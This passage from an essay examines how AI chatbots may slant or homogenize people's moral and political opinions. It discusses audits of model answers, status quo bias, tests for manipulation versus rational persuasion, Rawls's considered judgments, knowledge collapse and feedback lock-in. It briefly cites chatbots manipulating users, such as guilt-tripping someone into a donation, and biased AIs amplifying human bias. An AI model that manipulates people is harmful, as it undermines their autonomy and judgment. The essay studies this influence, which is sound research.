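The test therefore depends on a dated archive of models' answers, which researchers have to collect as they go along. Putting survey questions to a model is straightforward. Metaxa and Engler cite a 2023 paper that compared models' answers to existing opinion poll questions with Americans' answers. Because a model's answers vary, they recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. If a model supports the death penalty in 70% of its answers, 20 repetitions give a standard error of about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish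 a strong slant from an even split, but not a 60% slant.

A question's wording can create an apparent slant. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, even when the question was reworded so that "yes" meant the same thing as "no" had before. An archive should therefore include each question in both forms, such as whether abortion should be legal and whether it should be illegal.

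It should also cover the products people use. The same model can answer differently through an app than through the programming interface that researchers often query, because the company adds instructions, filters and web searches. Many chatbots now also remember earlier conversations. To test how much memory changes the answers, CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) sent election questions through the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five American states, just before the November 2026 midterms. Two AI judges rated how far each answer favoured either party. With memory switched on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. These results are preliminary, but if they hold, recording one position per question is a reasonable approximation for ChatGPT.

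A single audit soon goes out of date. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that the researchers repeated theirs about a week after the election. Before the vote, 78% of the answers to questions about whom to vote for cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, but none did afterwards. ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576. Part of this change may come from the questions, which now asked whom the user should have voted for. An archive of the exact prompts lets later researchers check for such differences.

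The slant may depend on existing law. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo, Canada. They gave six chatbots trade-offs between cutting emissions and another goal, such as protecting wildlife. Each trade-off appeared once as a proposed policy and once as an existing policy that might be repealed. The chatbots supported the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed, but only about 34% when it was new.

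Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) calls this 7.5 times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the rate only about doubled. The choice of chatbot accounted for just 6.2% of the variation, so all six showed largely the same preference for leaving things as they are. The study, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, also tested advice on cars, recipes and home heating, but all its policy questions concerned climate. PsyPost describes a similar preference in moral dilemmas, including one about whether to legalise a controversial practice.

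If chatbots also favour existing law on moral questions, the same chatbot should push people in different directions in different places. Texas has the death penalty and Michigan doesn't. Compared with non-users in their own state, heavy users in Texas should become more supportive of it and heavy users in Michigan more opposed. A national trend among young graduates would not produce that pattern. The prediction applies only if chatbots' answers reflect the law in the user's state, which researchers haven't yet established. In the Waterloo experiment, the prompt made clear which policy already existed, but a chatbot's answer to a question about the death penalty may not depend on the user's state. Monitoring projects could test this by posing as a resident of each state and asking chatbots the same question.

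## When a change caused by AI counts as a distortion

If a comparison between states showed that chatbots had made their heavy users in Texas more supportive of the death penalty, researchers would know what caused the change but not whether it was a distortion. Some of those Texans may have learned a relevant fact, while others may only have read the same opinion repeatedly. Books, teachers, broadcasters and arguments with friends have long changed people's moral views, and few people would call all of those changes distortions.

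The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes *manipulation*, which means influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, from *rational persuasion*, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, manipulation must also be deliberate. These definitions don't cover a chatbot whose training unintentionally made it lean to one side. Such a lean could still shift the opinions of millions of people for no good reason, so survey researchers need tests of the change itself rather than of anyone's motives.

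### Four tests

One test for distortion is whether people knew that something was influencing them. In the social media writing experiment, few participants noticed the assistant's slant, so the shift in their opinions would count as a distortion. But Jakesch and colleagues also judged the shift to be no greater than those people ordinarily encounter in advertising on television and the web. People presumably don't always notice that influence either, so by this test much of what shaped opinion before AI would also count as distortion. Awareness also doesn't make an influence legitimate. A chatbot can openly guilt-trip someone into a donation, and *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that many researchers don't think manipulation has to be hidden.

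Another test is whether reasons or mere repetition changed the person's mind. In the 2026 writing experiments, autocomplete suggestions shifted attitudes more than a list of the same arguments, so the arguments probably don't account for the whole shift. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a case in which the AI gave no arguments at all. Participants judged whether sets of twelve faces looked sadder or happier on average, then saw the AI's answer, which was "sadder" too often. Before any exposure to the AI, participants called 49.9% of the sets sadder. By the last of 300 rounds with it, that figure had risen to about 61% in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's.

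They cannot have been persuaded by reasons, because they received none. Yet Glickman and Sharot note that it can be perfectly rational for people to learn from an AI they believe is better at the task. People rely on testimony similarly when they follow a stranger's directions without asking for proof. Someone who defers to a chatbot on the death penalty may be doing the same, although it is much less clear what would make a chatbot better at judging that issue.

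A third approach is to tell people where the change came from and see whether they keep it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested this with shopping choices. Participants who had chosen a book could keep it or take cash, and they made that choice again after learning which products were sponsored. The nearest equivalent for opinions comes from the 2026 writing experiments, where some participants received a warning straight after writing. The warning did not reduce the shift in their opinions. They may have endorsed their new opinions, or they may have been unable to tell which of their thoughts had come from the assistant.

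The answer may also depend on whether researchers ask writers about a change in principle or when they are choosing which version to use. On average, the writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues objected most to seeming more extreme and less open to changing their views, but notices about these effects did not reliably deter them from choosing the AI version.

The last test is whether the new opinion survives hearing the other side, since a chatbot can mislead people using only true facts. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) observes that rational persuasion can do harm when people don't have access to all the important information. The *DeliberationBench* results are mildly reassuring, because conversations with language models changed beliefs in much the same way as deliberative polls, which present both sides. However, similar average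 changes don't show that any one person's new belief would have survived the opposing case.

Upbringing is the clearest case where the tests give different results. A child who learns from her parents that cruelty is wrong hears it many times, with few reasons, and doesn't think of it as influence. As an adult she endorses the belief, and no argument changes her mind. Persuasive chatbots showed nearly the opposite pattern. People could see that the chatbots were arguing a case, and the chatbots relied mostly on facts and evidence, though some of their claims were false. Ten months later, most of the effect was gone.

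Endorsement and exposure to the other side are more practical tests for surveys because they concern how a person holds an opinion now. An interviewer can't reconstruct how someone came to oppose euthanasia, but can present the best opposing argument and ask again. Researchers would need to compare the results with a baseline from before AI, since many people's opinions in 2019 would also have failed these tests.

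### The baseline as a standard

Even an opinion that passes every test can be wrong or lead to harm. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly argues that rational persuasion may be impermissible because it is harmful, even when it respects a person's autonomy. One might therefore want a standard for judging the opinions themselves, and the archived survey answers are an obvious candidate.

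The best argument for using archived surveys is that respondents formed their opinions without the influence of a few companies' AI systems. Parents, churches, newspapers and schools all misled people, but often in different directions, so some of their errors cancelled out. A slant in a chatbot with over a billion weekly users doesn't cancel out like this. The archives also record views that may vanish and how many people held them. If almost everyone agreed about euthanasia in 2040, an archive could show that people once disagreed about it.

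Past majorities held many views that most people now reject. In 1973 only 11% of Americans with an opinion called same-sex relations "not wrong at all". If chatbots had existed then and had made people more accepting, a researcher who used the 1973 answers as the standard would have counted every step towards today's majority view as a distortion. The standard would also depend on which year the researcher chose.

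A more fundamental objection is that a baseline shows what people thought, not what is right. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) that the objectivity of moral judgements depends on whether there is a reasonable method for deciding which ones to accept, not on what caused them. If he is right, whether AI influenced an opinion doesn't determine how sound it is. The argument from independent sources still holds, but it supports keeping many sources of influence and gives no reason to prefer the survey percentages from 2022.

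### What people would think on reflection

A survey may not record what people would think if they considered the question properly. Rawls set out conditions for the judgments that deserve weight, which he called *considered judgments*. A typical survey answer to a moral question meets only some of those conditions.

| Rawls's condition | A typical survey answer |
|---|---|
| The person faces no consequences and has nothing to gain | Mostly met, because answers are confidential |
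| The case is a real conflict between people's interests | Usually not met, because questions are general |
| The person has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side | Not required before answering |
| The person feels certain | Often not recorded |
| Competent people judge similar cases the same way at different times | Often not met |

Long before chatbots, about one in nine members of the General Social Survey's panels changed their answer within two years on whether abortion should be legal after rape. Rawls's stability condition also excludes questions on which competent people are deeply divided. Americans split about 60 to 40 on whether abortion should be legal for any reason, so there may be no considered judgments on it in his sense. Excluding such questions made sense for Rawls, who wanted secure cases from which to work out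 moral principles, but it leaves out many of the disputes that pollsters care about most.

A quick answer to a survey question is weak evidence of what someone would conclude on reflection. If a chatbot makes the risk of executing an innocent person come to mind first, more people may tell a pollster that they oppose the death penalty. After a weekend of discussion, those people might reach the same conclusions they would have reached without the chatbot.

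Philosophers dispute how much these conditions achieve, since someone can be well informed, calm and disinterested and still be confident of something grossly mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls later used considered judgments as the starting point for *reflective equilibrium*, a method in which people adjust their judgments and principles until the two are consistent. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, would drop the conditions and let people assess doubtful views during reflection instead. People would then assess an opinion from a chatbot the same way as one from a parent, by whether it fits their other convictions and the arguments on each side.

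Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's earlier judgements deserve any priority. The encyclopedia contrasts Elgin's view, that people need a reason to abandon those judgements, with a view that gives them no priority. Elgin's view suggests that the old answers in a baseline survey would not be correct by default, but that a large departure from them would call for a reason. This is only an analogy, since Elgin is concerned with one person's reflection and a survey compares populations.

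### Agreement and lost dissent

Homogenization raises a separate problem, because people may agree more either because they corrected errors or because dissenting views disappeared. In an invented example, the true answer to a question is 50%. Half the population guesses 30% and half guesses 70%, so the standard deviation is 20 points. After consulting an accurate chatbot, they guess 45% and 55%. After consulting a biased one, they guess 70% and 80%. The standard deviation falls to 5 points in both cases, but the average error falls from 20 points to 5 with the accurate chatbot and rises to 25 with the biased one.

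In experiments, AI has both worsened and improved people's judgements. Glickman and Sharot found that a biased AI made judgements worse, while an accurate one improved them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatbots also improved judgements on the tasks that had a correct answer.

Researchers can't look up the correct opinion on the death penalty, but they can check the factual beliefs behind people's opinions, such as what the law allows or how often courts overturn convictions. If opinions converged while these beliefs became more accurate, a reasonable explanation would be that people had corrected their mistakes. Researchers could also ask people to give the best argument against their own view. Suppose 5% of people oppose a practice in each of two countries, but most of the others can explain the opponents' reasons in the first country and nobody else knows them in the second. The second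 country has lost more, because people there would find it harder to notice if the majority were wrong.

Some researchers fear a broader loss they call *knowledge collapse*, in which people rely on AI systems that pass on an ever narrower part of human knowledge. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a theoretical model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, in which AI advice improves individual decisions but gives people less reason to learn. The community's shared knowledge depends on that learning, so it shrinks over time, and this could happen even if every answer the AI gave were correct.

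Wright and colleagues found that chatbots' answers are less varied than Google search results but are generally becoming more varied, so they don't show a knowledge collapse so far. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) presents the study as a warning that the risk is growing. But Isabelle Augenstein, the study's senior author, says in TechRadar's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* that knowledge collapse "is not happening yet".

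### The lock-in argument

Feedback between models and their users might fix current opinions in place. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and then learn from those people again. Users take a model's answer as independent confirmation, although it is partly made up of their own earlier beliefs.

Suppose ten people each have one piece of evidence about a question, and a chatbot learns what all ten believe. Each person adds the chatbot's ten pieces to their own and becomes as confident as if they had eleven. When the chatbot learns from them again, it counts 110 pieces, although only ten exist. People continue to find new evidence, but only one piece at a time, so new evidence soon makes no noticeable difference and any error in the early evidence remains.

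The model accounts for people's incomplete trust in a chatbot. In a group of *N*, made up of one chatbot and *N* − 1 people, the chatbot gives each person's belief a weight *λ*₁ and each person gives the chatbot's belief a weight *λ*₂. If (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ is at most 1, everybody eventually reaches the truth. Above 1, the false confidence reinforces itself and the probability of reaching the truth is zero. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross this threshold. A very large population doesn't necessarily cross it, because people tend to give each member's belief less weight as a group grows.

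Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 artificial people and an authority that summarised their beliefs, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano playing every role. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, beliefs clustered near one extreme. But the artificial people received no new evidence from outside, and their behaviour may reflect how one small language model responds to instructions more than how people change their minds.

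The study's real-world data come from WildChat, a collection of messages from 167,062 users of a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. Over a year, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts fell in users' messages to GPT-4 and rose in their messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were significant.

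These results are weak evidence of lock-in. A message shows what someone asked about, which may have little to do with what they believe. A new version may also be better at different tasks, so people may change what they use it for. The researchers did not observe whether the new versions had learned from opinions that earlier versions had influenced, so they can't show that the whole loop occurred. They call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

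Glickman and Sharot come closer to demonstrating the loop itself. People who judged the faces on their own chose "sadder" 53% of the time (the correct figure was 50%). An AI trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time, and it then made new participants more biased. When people took the AI's place, the bias did not grow. The AI exaggerated the bias because favouring the more common answer improves predictions when the data are inconsistent, much as a model can score better by always giving the majority's opinion. However, the experiment covered only one turn of the loop, and its task was one that few people have convictions about.

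Several things work against lock-in outside the laboratory. People check facts and talk to one another, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that models may acquire some abilities independently of humans. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) identifies the variety of available models as another protection. Parikh found that 105 models mostly name the same tree, however, which suggests that this protection may be limited. Chatbots' lean towards existing policy would make lock-in more likely. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it has locked in a population's moral views.

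Lock-in should look different from ordinary agreement in a survey, because people who agree can still change their minds together after a court ruling, a war or a new discovery. If heavy chatbot users' opinions consistently moved less after such events than those of similar non-users, that would be better evidence of lock-in than any fall in the spread of answers.
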